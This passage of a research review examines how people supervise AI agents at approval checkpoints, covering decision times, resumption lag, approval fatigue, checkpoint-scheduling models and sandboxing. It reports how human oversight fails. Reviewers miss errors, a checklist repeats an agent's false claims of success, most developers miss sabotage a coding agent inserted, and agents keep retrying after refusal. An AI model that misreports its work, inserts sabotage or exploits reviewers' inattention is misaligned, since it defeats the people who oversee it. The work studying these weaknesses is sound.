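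The median decision took 22 seconds longer with the log than with the bare prompt. The exact details accounted for about seven of those seconds, and the user's instructions and the agent's history accounted for the other 15. Those 15 seconds are a rough measure of how long people take to read a short history and work out what it means for the request. Linking the facts saved only about five seconds, which suggests that people spent most of the extra time reading rather than piecing the steps together.

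The 22 seconds are not a resumption lag, because the participants were learning about the task for the first time. They had not written the instructions, started the agent or turned to other work, so they had no fading goal to recall and no place in the task to find again.

For a real reviewer, the 22 seconds are closest to the part of rebuild time spent reading about the agent's steps. The developer in the login example might need less time because they wrote the instructions and may still remember them, or much more if the agent has done a lot. The experiment's workflows had at most 12 steps, close to the roughly ten actions per prompt that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, but the log described each step briefly.

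Real agents produce far more text. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task. It also gives an average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction. At that speed, reading the full record would take more than 13 minutes, and a reader would get through only about 150 words in the 38.6 seconds that people spent with the log. A reviewer who answers in half a minute after such a run must have relied on a summary or read only a small part of the record.

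### Checking a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they switched between them as a reviewer with several agents would. The researchers recorded what participants missed and said, but did not report times for their returns to a task. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants finished with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed this, but none of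 them got the right answer.

Some participants found the agent's summaries and screenshots useful for catching up. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. One said that if they didn't check immediately or missed the point, it was "hard for me to go back".

The second study asked participants to imagine that they had given the agent a task and were returning after it had finished. They judged the agent's answers with the help of one of three summaries:

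- With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they took 6.5 minutes on average and judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly.
- With a written explanation linked to screenshots, they also took 6.5 minutes and judged 52% correctly.
- With a checklist of requirements and assumptions, they took 8.7 minutes and judged 65% correctly.

These times are long partly because they include the time participants spent thinking aloud and typing their reasons. The checklist seems to have made people slower and more accurate, but each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain the difference.

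In the third study, which was a fairer comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used Magentic-UI's original log for four answers and a new interface for the other four. The new interface combined the log with the checklist and highlighted the evidence for each item. A timer turned red after five minutes. Timing stopped when participants submitted a yes or no, before they rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and explained their answer.

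Participants took an average of 233 seconds with the log and 221 seconds with the new interface, and their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The table breaks these results down by outcome, using counts calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Outcome | Original log: count, average time, confidence | New interface: count, average time, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13; 271 s; 3.54 | 13; 230 s; 4.23 |
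| Accepted a wrong answer | 11; 252 s; 3.64 | 11; 234 s; 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 22; 208 s; 5.05 | 24; 211 s; 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2; 151 s; 1.50 | None |

Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected when using the log. Participants found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but they did not find more of them.

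The new interface also made participants more confident when they were wrong. With it, people who accepted a wrong answer were slightly more confident than people who accepted a right one. Overall, confidence rose by 0.56 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.18. With only 12 participants, neither effect is certain, but confidence rose more, by 0.85, among people who missed an error, and the interval for that increase just excludes zero.

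Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

Participants in this study needed minutes because they could open the websites and redo the research themselves, and many did. Those in Hossain and colleagues' study needed seconds to judge a single action, since they had a complete record on one screen and only had to compare it with the user's instructions.

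### Answering a series of short requests

The shortest times come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over one day, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were what Yan calls overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

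One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and then answered the requests that their "ask" rules triggered.

| Group | Requests per person | Total time | Time per request | Overreach requests approved |
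|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 142.1 s | 7.9 s | 40.3% |
| Decided actions referred by a model | 10 | 120.0 s | 12.0 s | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 128.8 s, including setting the rules | 9.0 s | 66.8% |

Dividing Yan's total times by the number of requests gives the time per request for the first two groups. For the third group, Yan separately reports 3,414.6 seconds of decision time for 381 requests, or 9 seconds each. The remaining time, about 31 seconds per person, went to setting the rules. Because of that setup, the third group didn't reliably save time compared with the first. The estimated saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost.

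The participants who set their own rules also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked to approve every action, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out for this group, participants had approved 133 and the rules had allowed 15 automatically.

People who felt strongly about private messages could choose "never" and would then not see the request, so the approval rate for that request probably reflects people who were more willing to approve it. Approving also wasn't always a mistake. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the offer.

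But this doesn't explain everything. Before the task, participants in the third group had said whether the assistant should ever take certain actions on its own. They later received 56 overreach requests for actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of these in a session that lasted around 11 minutes. They may have reconsidered, or they may have approved the requests without thinking back to their earlier answers, since nine seconds per request is enough time for either.

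### Fast decisions and sound ones

Of the four interfaces, people took longest with the ones that gave them the history, and they approved fewer unsafe requests with those. The extra time may not be the reason, because those interfaces also gave them more to read. The bare prompt left out the fact that the report contained raw invoice rows, so people who saw only that prompt could not have learned this by looking at it for longer.

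When people have the same information, time seems to matter much less. With the original Magentic-UI log, participants who rejected a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds, and those who accepted one took 252. With the new interface, those who accepted a wrong answer took four seconds longer than those who rejected one. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules spent about a second longer on each request than people who decided on every action individually, and they approved far more overreach. Yan's averages cover all kinds of request, so they don't show how long people spent on requests that overreached.

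If a reviewer spends very little time at a checkpoint with a lot to read, they can't have read it all. A longer time means they could have, but not that they did or that they looked at the right part. Many of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants checked the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots but missed an error elsewhere.

An interface can speed up review without producing false confidence. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people given linked facts were faster than those given the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The most likely reason is that their summaries were correct, whereas the Magentic-UI checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. If so, reviewers can safely save time this way only when the summary is correct.

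Hossain and colleagues separately tested their own software, which builds its summaries from recorded events rather than from the agent's account. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who trusted the summary would have no warning about the seven. The software can also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. Blocking the clear cases would leave a reviewer with fewer decisions and more time for each.

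Even an explicit warning may not be enough if the reviewer barely reads. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

Reviewers can't always tell when they have been careless. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that when they are really busy, they "might not even realize" they are working mindlessly. In Yan's experiment, all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, including the group that let through the most overreach.

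### Returning after a real gap

No known study has timed reviewers returning to an agent's task after a real break. Companies that run coding agents could estimate how long reviewers take from their usage logs, and some may have done so without publishing the results. The planned study by Hapuarachchi and Edwards would include real breaks but has no results yet.

Several studies come close to measuring how long a reviewer spends at a checkpoint. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 11 of the 12 participants reported switching to another work task while an agent ran. Long and colleagues watched 16 developers run several agents at once, but used ratings to measure the difficulty of switching. Before the experiment, 15 of the 16 said they had trouble reconstructing why their agents had made particular decisions. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks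 13.54% faster when they confirmed the agent's work partway through, but that figure covers the whole task.

The closest evidence about what reviewers do when they return to an interrupted task comes from ordinary code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) reports that in about two-thirds of interrupted reviews, the reviewer went straight back to judging the code or choosing what to look at next. In the rest, the reviewer started over and reread everything. One reviewer described the second reading as faster but still necessary.

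If agent reviewers behave similarly, an interruption in the middle of a review could make them reread most of the change. For a large change, that would take minutes, compared with the seconds of resumption lag measured in laboratories. The comparison with code review is imperfect because code usually stays the same while a review is paused, whereas an agent that keeps working can make the first reading out of date.

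Short decision times don't show that returning to a task is easy. If the developer in the login example approves the deletion in 16 seconds, they may have read the log in another window before opening the request, trusted the agent's summary, or approved without rebuilding their understanding of the task. Careless approvals lower the average decision time, so returning would look easiest where people review least carefully.

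To tell these cases apart, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording approval times alongside how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. It also recommends planting requests that contain a serious mistake, which the software blocks before they can do harm. If a reviewer approves ordinary requests quickly but catches the planted ones, their speed is probably not a problem.

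For agents that work more independently and hand over to a person only when necessary, the same proposal separates the time until the person acknowledges the handover from the time until they are in competent control. Acknowledgement is easy to log, but someone has to define competent control for each task. In the login example, it could begin when the developer can name the accounts that still depend on the old table.

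## Does the cost rise when checkpoints come more often?

More checkpoints probably increase the total time a reviewer spends returning to an agent's task, even though each return gets shorter. They can still save time overall by catching an error before the agent builds on it. In an experiment with 48 people, a few checks during the run shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, but the participants had no other work for the checks to interrupt. Frequent requests also seem to make people read less, so response times in a log may understate how long a careful return would take.

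### From one return to the total

Suppose an agent runs for a time *T* and stops at *k* evenly spaced checkpoints, the last one at the end. The reviewer leaves whenever the agent is running, so every gap lasts *T*/*k*. If *R*(*g*) is the resumption lag after a gap *g*, the reviewer's total lag is:

*total lag* = *k* · *R*(*T*/*k*)

Doubling the number of checkpoints halves each gap. If the lag also halves, the total lag stays the same, but if it shrinks by less than half, the total rises. With *g* = *T*/*k*, the total is *T* · *R*(*g*)/*g*, the length of the run multiplied by the lag per minute away. If the lag grows less than proportionally with the gap, shorter gaps have a higher lag per minute, so the total rises with *k*. This derivation is arithmetic, not a published result, and it also holds if *R* stands for rebuild time.

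As an invented example, suppose *R*(*g*) = 10 s + 5 s · √*g*, with *g* in minutes, and the agent runs for an hour.

| Checkpoints | Gap | One return | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 49 s | 49 s |
| 4 | 15 min | 29 s | 117 s |
| 12 | 5 min | 21 s | 254 s |
| 60 | 1 min | 15 s | 900 s |

With 60 checkpoints, each return takes less than a third as long as the single return after an hour, but the 60 returns together take 18 times as long. Two-thirds of the 900 seconds come from the fixed ten seconds the reviewer spends on every return, however short the gap.

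In laboratory studies, resumption lag grows less than proportionally with the length of the interruption. On Monk and colleagues' curve for a video recorder task, one 58-second interruption produces a lag of 1.8 seconds, while 19 interruptions of about three seconds each would produce a total lag of about 24 seconds. In the Tower of London task, tripling the interruption's length made the next move take only a quarter longer. In both studies, people returned to their own work, which had not changed during the interruption.

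A reviewer also has to read what the agent did. If the log grows steadily and the reviewer reads all of it, the reading time at each checkpoint is proportional to the time since the last one. More frequent checkpoints then don't change the total reading time, because the reviewer reads the same log whether in 60 short sittings or one long one. They increase only the total time spent on the other parts of returning to the task.

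More checkpoints would reduce the total lag only if *R* grew faster than the gap. This could happen when an agent's changes depend on each other, so that 100 edits take more than twice as long to understand as 50. The oldest accounts in the login example show how one change can alter the meaning of a later one, but no one has measured how review time grows with the length of a run.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer leaves each time. With a request every minute, many people would stay and watch, which avoids the lag but uses up the whole hour. Practice might shorten later returns. The formula also leaves out the time lost on the bug report with each return.

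Some agents in use stop often for a person, while others run to the end before a single review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work and talked most about reviewing the result after the run.

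### What an early check saves

An agent that makes an early mistake may spend the rest of the run building on it. *When Should Users Check?*, by Zhou and colleagues, weighs this loss against the time checks take. The researchers first watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said that if every step needed a check, "I'd rather do it myself".

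Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same four stages. They first checked whether the result matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to change, and the agent redid the work from that step onwards. All 40 trials included the first stage, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

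Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time to finish a task. In simplified notation, with *i* as the last step the user has verified and *j* as the next checkpoint:

*E*[*i*, *j*] = confirm + *P*(no error) · *V*[*j*] + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) · (diagnose + correct + redo + *V*[*m* − 1])

The user always spends time confirming step *j*. If every step up to *j* is correct, the remaining time is *V*[*j*], the expected time from there to the end with the best choice of later checkpoints. Otherwise, the first error is at some step *m* between *i* + 1 and *j*, and the sum covers every possible *m*. The user inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m* and corrects the mistake, the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and the process continues from the last correct step, *m* − 1. A program can calculate the best checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task.

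The model places more checkpoints when the agent is less reliable. In a simulated task of 16 steps, it placed one after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. When the agent got 99% right, the model placed only one, at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable, it placed more checkpoints around them.

Average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one system needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

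### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played the cooking game Overcooked, in runs of 8 to 16 steps. Each of the 48 participants did each kind of task twice, once with checkpoints where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds without them. The checks reduced the time by 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Almost all of the reduction came from tasks with early mistakes, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks cut the time by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

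Across both conditions, participants averaged 32 seconds per task confirming, 22 seconds diagnosing and 196 seconds waiting for the agent. With intermediate checks, each confirmation took 38% less time because participants had fewer steps to consider, but they spent more time on confirmations in total. This matches the pattern described by the total-lag formula, although these participants were reviewing an agent's work without having been away. They still saved time overall because diagnosis took 17% less time and redoing steps took 22% less.

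The 13.54% saving probably overstates what the checks would save in ordinary use. Both trials in each compared pair contained a mistake at the same point, and participants did only one extra trial without any mistake. In a run without mistakes, intermediate checks can only add time. At the accuracy the researchers assumed for each step, about a third of runs would contain no mistake. More reliable agents would have more such runs, although the number of checks set by the model would also fall.

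Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most also disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But between checks they had been looking at a screen that showed the agent was working. People interrupted during other work, such as a developer in the middle of a bug report, might answer differently.

### Adding the cost of having been away

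The model has no separate term for resumption lag, the time a reviewer needs to pick the task up again after being away. Its confirmation time can vary with the number of steps since the last check, so it could include this lag. But Zhou and colleagues took their confirmation times from people who had stayed with the task.

A small example shows how such extra time can change the answer. Suppose a task has two steps, the agent has a 50% chance of getting each step right, and confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time because the user has to correct every mistake under either schedule.

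If the reviewer checks each step, the expected cost *c* of getting one step right is one unit for the check plus, half the time, one unit for diagnosis, one for the redo and another *c* for the new attempt:

*c* = 1 + ½ · (1 + 1 + *c*)

This gives *c* = 4, so the two steps cost 8.

If the reviewer checks only at the end, the first step is wrong half the time. The reviewer then diagnoses one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole task needs checking again. A quarter of the time, only the second step is wrong. The reviewer then diagnoses two steps, the agent redoes one, and getting that last step right costs another 4. The expected cost *e* is:

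*e* = 1 + ½ · (1 + 2 + *e*) + ¼ · (2 + 1 + 4)

This gives *e* = 8.5, so checking each step is slightly cheaper. But it requires four checks on average, compared with three for checking at the end. If every check costs one extra unit because the reviewer has to return to the task first, the order reverses:

| | Check each step | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of checks | 4 | 3 |
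| Cost if the reviewer stays | 8 | 8.5 |
| Cost with one extra unit per check | 12 | 11.5 |

The two schedules take the same total time when returning adds half a unit. In practice, returning would take somewhat longer after two steps than after one, which would make checking each step more favourable. The example also uses an agent that fails far more often than anyone would accept, so it shows only that the time needed to return can change which schedule is best, not how often it does.

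The model counts the agent's redo time as time the user loses, which is right for someone watching a loading screen. A developer who works on a bug report meanwhile loses less. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best checkpoints were further apart when confirmation took longer or the redo was shorter. A reviewer with other work takes longer to confirm and loses less time to redos, so the best schedule would probably have fewer checkpoints than the one in the experiment.

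An agent's mistakes can do lasting damage as well as waste time. If the agent deletes the wrong table, redoing the step won't bring the records back. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for actions with serious consequences, however accurate the agent seems to be.

### When people stop reading

The model also assumes that a check always reveals any mistake. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, even the attentive participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. If people check less carefully as requests become more frequent, extra checkpoints still take time but catch fewer mistakes.

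Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Early in a session, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%.

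This fits approval fatigue, but other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result compares different people at different points. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

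Fatigue can't explain most of the failures either, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have expected any danger in a test environment. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were unsafe, people shown the least detailed prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe ones. The experiments differ in many ways, but people probably check more carefully when bad requests are common. Reducing the number of prompts without changing their content would leave much of this problem unsolved.

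*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 people who use agents. Only three said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent more.

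Refusing a request can also lead to more requests. One practitioner turned down several, and the agent kept trying another way. A reviewer who says no may therefore face more checkpoints than one who says yes, which gives people another reason to approve.

Many users respond by removing the checkpoints. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions accumulate because current systems have no systematic way to narrow them.

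### Why the log may not show a rising cost

If reviewers stop reading the requests, extra requests may add little to the total time they spend. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 18 requests took only 18% longer than people who answered ten, though the ten requests may have been harder. The group with 18 didn't approve more overreach, so 18 short requests were probably too few to make people careless.

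Data from code review show why response times are hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments on specific lines, but took longer to respond. The paper's preferred explanation is that code waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading it.

Reviewers may have had good reason to relax if the agents had proved reliable. The paper finds this explanation less likely because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. It argues that reviewers with justified trust would have approved more but still inspected the code as closely. That argument is not conclusive, since checking a reliable agent less is also a sensible use of time, and the paper accepts that it can't rule out justified trust.

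*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of code review, found that reviewers' approval rate changed steadily over successive reviews, with no sudden shift after a certain number. It found no decline in the language of their comments. If approval fatigue builds up like this, there may be no number of requests low enough to avoid it.

Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each approval as the number of approvals grows. It cites an approval rate of about 93%, which is as hard to interpret as the 97% mentioned earlier. A better study would compare the same reviewer's answers to harmful requests after few and after many harmless ones, and record how long the reviewer had each request open.

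### How long a failure keeps people careful

People become more careful when something visibly goes wrong, but the effect may not last. *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's bill.

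Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may have restored participants' trust in the agent.

The evidence is thin because only six people had the correct task in between. The hidden defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest, though the difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for difficulty. The two groups' results add up to 13 fixed defects, but the paper's overall rate of 40% for defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 of 35. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

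Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before a failure, so having seen one also made no difference overall. Their fix rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their results. Some of what they learned evidently lasted, though they may also have become more familiar with the tasks.

If reviewers do become less careful after one success, frequent checkpoints make the problem worse. An agent that makes one mistake an hour sends few correct requests between mistakes if it stops every half hour, but dozens if it stops every minute. With frequent stops, nearly every harmful request would follow a harmless one, when the reviewer is least alert.

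Doing more during a review didn't ensure success either. In 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but they fixed only 28 defects. In 23 cases, they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show how much more reading would have helped.

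### Removing requests instead of speeding them up

A sandbox reduces the number of checkpoints because the agent asks for approval only to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, including on any program the agent starts.

Under the invented formula above, an 84% cut in prompts would reduce the 60 checkpoints to an average of 9.6 and the total lag from 900 to 216 seconds. The lag would fall by 76%, slightly less than the number of prompts, because each remaining return follows a longer gap and so has a longer lag.

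The actual saving could be much smaller. Prompts often come in bursts, and a reviewer who stays at the screen for a whole burst has to return only once. If the sandbox removes two prompts from a burst of three, the reviewer still has to return for the remaining one. Anthropic gives no figures for how often users had left, how long they took to answer or how difficult the remaining requests were. The result also comes from the company's own staff, whose projects and settings may suit the sandbox unusually well.

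Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that sandboxes can block legitimate work, such as building a project or running its tests. Some tools then ask whether to run the command without the sandbox, and repeated questions lead users to turn the sandbox off. An agent can still delete project files inside the sandbox.

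The same researchers note that careful reading can't catch every danger. When a reviewer is asked to approve an ordinary build command, they can't tell from the prompt that a malicious package will read the user's private keys when the command runs.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effect of each command and undo it, and the user mainly reviews the final result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, the agent noticed and reversed those effects itself. In the other three, the changes were still set aside for the user to accept or reject.

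This brings the number of checkpoints close to one per run, with the drawbacks that Zhou and colleagues found in checking only at the end. An early mistake can still waste the whole run, and the reviewer faces a long list of changes after a long gap. But the reviewer can reject those changes before they take effect, so the original files are safe even if the run is wasted. This protection covers only the file system. In the login example, the old table is in a database outside the project, so the developer would still have to return before the agent deleted it.

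## What does other work add to the cost of returning?

Other work leaves a reviewer less chance to rehearse the agent's task, and thoughts about that work can carry over into the review. The reviewer also has to resume the other work afterwards, so one checkpoint can cause two resumption lags. Researchers have tested two tools that help people follow running agents, but neither test measured how long people took to return to a task. As a rough estimate, based on a formula from research on supervising robots, the number of agents one person can supervise could fall from almost eight to five if rebuilding context adds a minute to each return.

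Lost rehearsal has the most laboratory support, since people who did sums or judged letters during an interruption resumed more slowly than people who had nothing to do. The developer in the login example can keep the goal of moving the records in mind while waiting for a page to load, but would struggle to do so while tracing a difficult bug. Rehearsal doesn't help with the agent's steps, though, because the developer never saw them.

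### Thoughts that carry over

Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, examined how one task affects the next. On her university web page, Leroy explains that when people switch tasks, part of their attention stays with the first. She calls this attention residue.

In one of Leroy's two experiments, participants did a word task and then evaluated CVs. The British Psychological Society reports that those who finished the word task under time pressure did better on the CVs than both those who didn't finish it and those who finished it without time pressure. The time-pressured finishers were also the most confident that they had fully completed the word task. Leroy's theory is that finishing under pressure gives people a sense of closure, which frees their attention for the next task.

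In two experiments, Leroy found that people had difficulty turning their attention away from an unfinished task and then did worse on the next one. Approval notifications often arrive when the reviewer's other work is unfinished. A developer who opens the deletion request halfway through tracing a bug may still be partly thinking about the bug while reading the request. They could then miss a problem without taking any longer to answer, so the effect wouldn't show in a log of decision times.

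Residue could also carry over from the agent's task to the bug report. The developer can't finish the login change before switching, because the agent is still working on it. But they have finished writing the request, and handing it over may provide some closure. Leroy's participants did both tasks themselves, so her experiments don't show whether residue or closure is more likely.

Leroy and Glomb later proposed a remedy, a short "ready-to-resume" plan that people write before switching tasks. The University of Washington describes it as a note of where the person left off, where to resume and what challenges remain, and says that a minute is enough. An agent at a checkpoint can wait that long, so the developer can write a note about the bug before opening the agent's request. A note about the agent's task is harder to justify for short runs. The median coding agent turn lasts about a minute,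 so writing the note would take as long as the run.

### One checkpoint, two returns

After answering the agent, the developer has to find their place in the bug report again. This second lag could be longer than the first. Iqbal and Horvitz recorded 10 to 15 minutes for this kind of return after alerts, although that included time spent on detours. An approval log doesn't record the second lag.

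Suppose a developer works on a bug report while an agent runs for ten minutes between checkpoints. The developer answers each of the agent's requests promptly and takes 90 seconds to judge it. With no lag, they could spend ten of every 11.5 minutes on the bug report, or 87% of their time. If they also need 60 seconds to rebuild context before judging, the share falls to 80%. If they then need another 60 seconds to resume the bug report, they work on it productively for only nine of every 12.5 minutes, or 72%. In this invented example, counting only the lag in returning to the agent's task would miss about half of the loss.

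People also report that an agent disrupts their other work before they return to it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, six of the 16 people who tested a new tool described a second interruption, when they had to leave a side task to deal with the agent. One said they were constantly checking, so that "your vigilance is everywhere". The paper argues that people don't switch cleanly from an agent to another task. The agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so they have to keep an eye on it while doing something else. This slows the other work during the gap, and neither resumption lag nor decision time includes that slowdown. A reliable notification should reduce it if the person trusts the notification enough to stop checking.

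### Why people leave a running agent

The same researchers first interviewed 12 software engineers, designers and researchers who use agents daily at a large technology company. The participants' waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes, and they found it hard to decide how to use a wait because they couldn't predict its length. One said a task might take "five seconds, or like an hour".

Ten of the 12 interviewees often stayed to watch for mistakes. This sometimes worked, and one of them stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's log unreadable, and watching often felt like wasted time. Even while watching, they could miss the end of a run, which one interviewee said happened all the time.

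Almost all interviewees sometimes switched to other work instead, and seven used their phone or social media. These activities often kept them away longer than they had intended, and they lost track of what the agent was doing. Some opened a second chat to plan their next step, but it did not have the context from the first, and they sometimes started another agent run just to gather that context again.

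### Staying close to the task

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent, to give people a reason to stay. Sidecar can read the agent's conversation and work so far but can't change them. It lists choices the agent made that the user didn't specify, along with ideas the user may want to explore. The user can ask about either and draft the next request while the agent is running.

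Sixteen people tested Sidecar. Half made short videos with an agent, and the other half built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and another without it, spending about 15 minutes on each. The researchers encouraged them to spend the waits as they normally would. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

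| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three rating differences were statistically significant. Participants stayed closer to the task with Sidecar but found it more demanding. They welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about the task itself. The rest went into interpreting suggestions and working out how they related to what the agent was doing. One participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and described a loop of thinking further and further ahead.

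Using Sidecar to stay close to the agent didn't clearly help participants follow its work. They rated their understanding of what it was doing at 5.0 with Sidecar and 4.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Six participants found an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, which suggests that people can catch mistakes early this way. It doesn't show that they would have less to catch up on at the next checkpoint.

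The time on other tabs is also an imperfect measure of attention. One participant picked up their phone so that the agent would stay visible on the screen, which would be logged as staying. The sessions were short, and five participants said the novelty of Sidecar had made them more engaged, so the difference might shrink with regular use.

Even without Sidecar, participants left the tab in fewer than half of the waits. The earlier calculation of total lag, in which the reviewer leaves every time the agent runs, would therefore overestimate returns for waits of about a minute. People probably leave more often when the wait is longer or the screen shows less. Participants who made videos switched away much more than those who built web tools, and the video agent showed little more than a spinner while it worked.

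Sidecar gives people more work on the same task in place of other work, so they don't have to return to it. That suits someone who would otherwise have browsed lunch menus, as one participant did. A developer with an urgent bug would gain less, because the bug would still need fixing after the agent finished. The experiment didn't measure whether people got more done overall.

### Filling the wait with more agents

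Many developers start other agents while they wait for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation in June 2026. On average, they estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several AI sessions at once, most commonly three. They did this mainly to use the time they would have spent waiting for a single agent. The interrupting task is then another agent's task, which the developer has to leave in order to return to the first.

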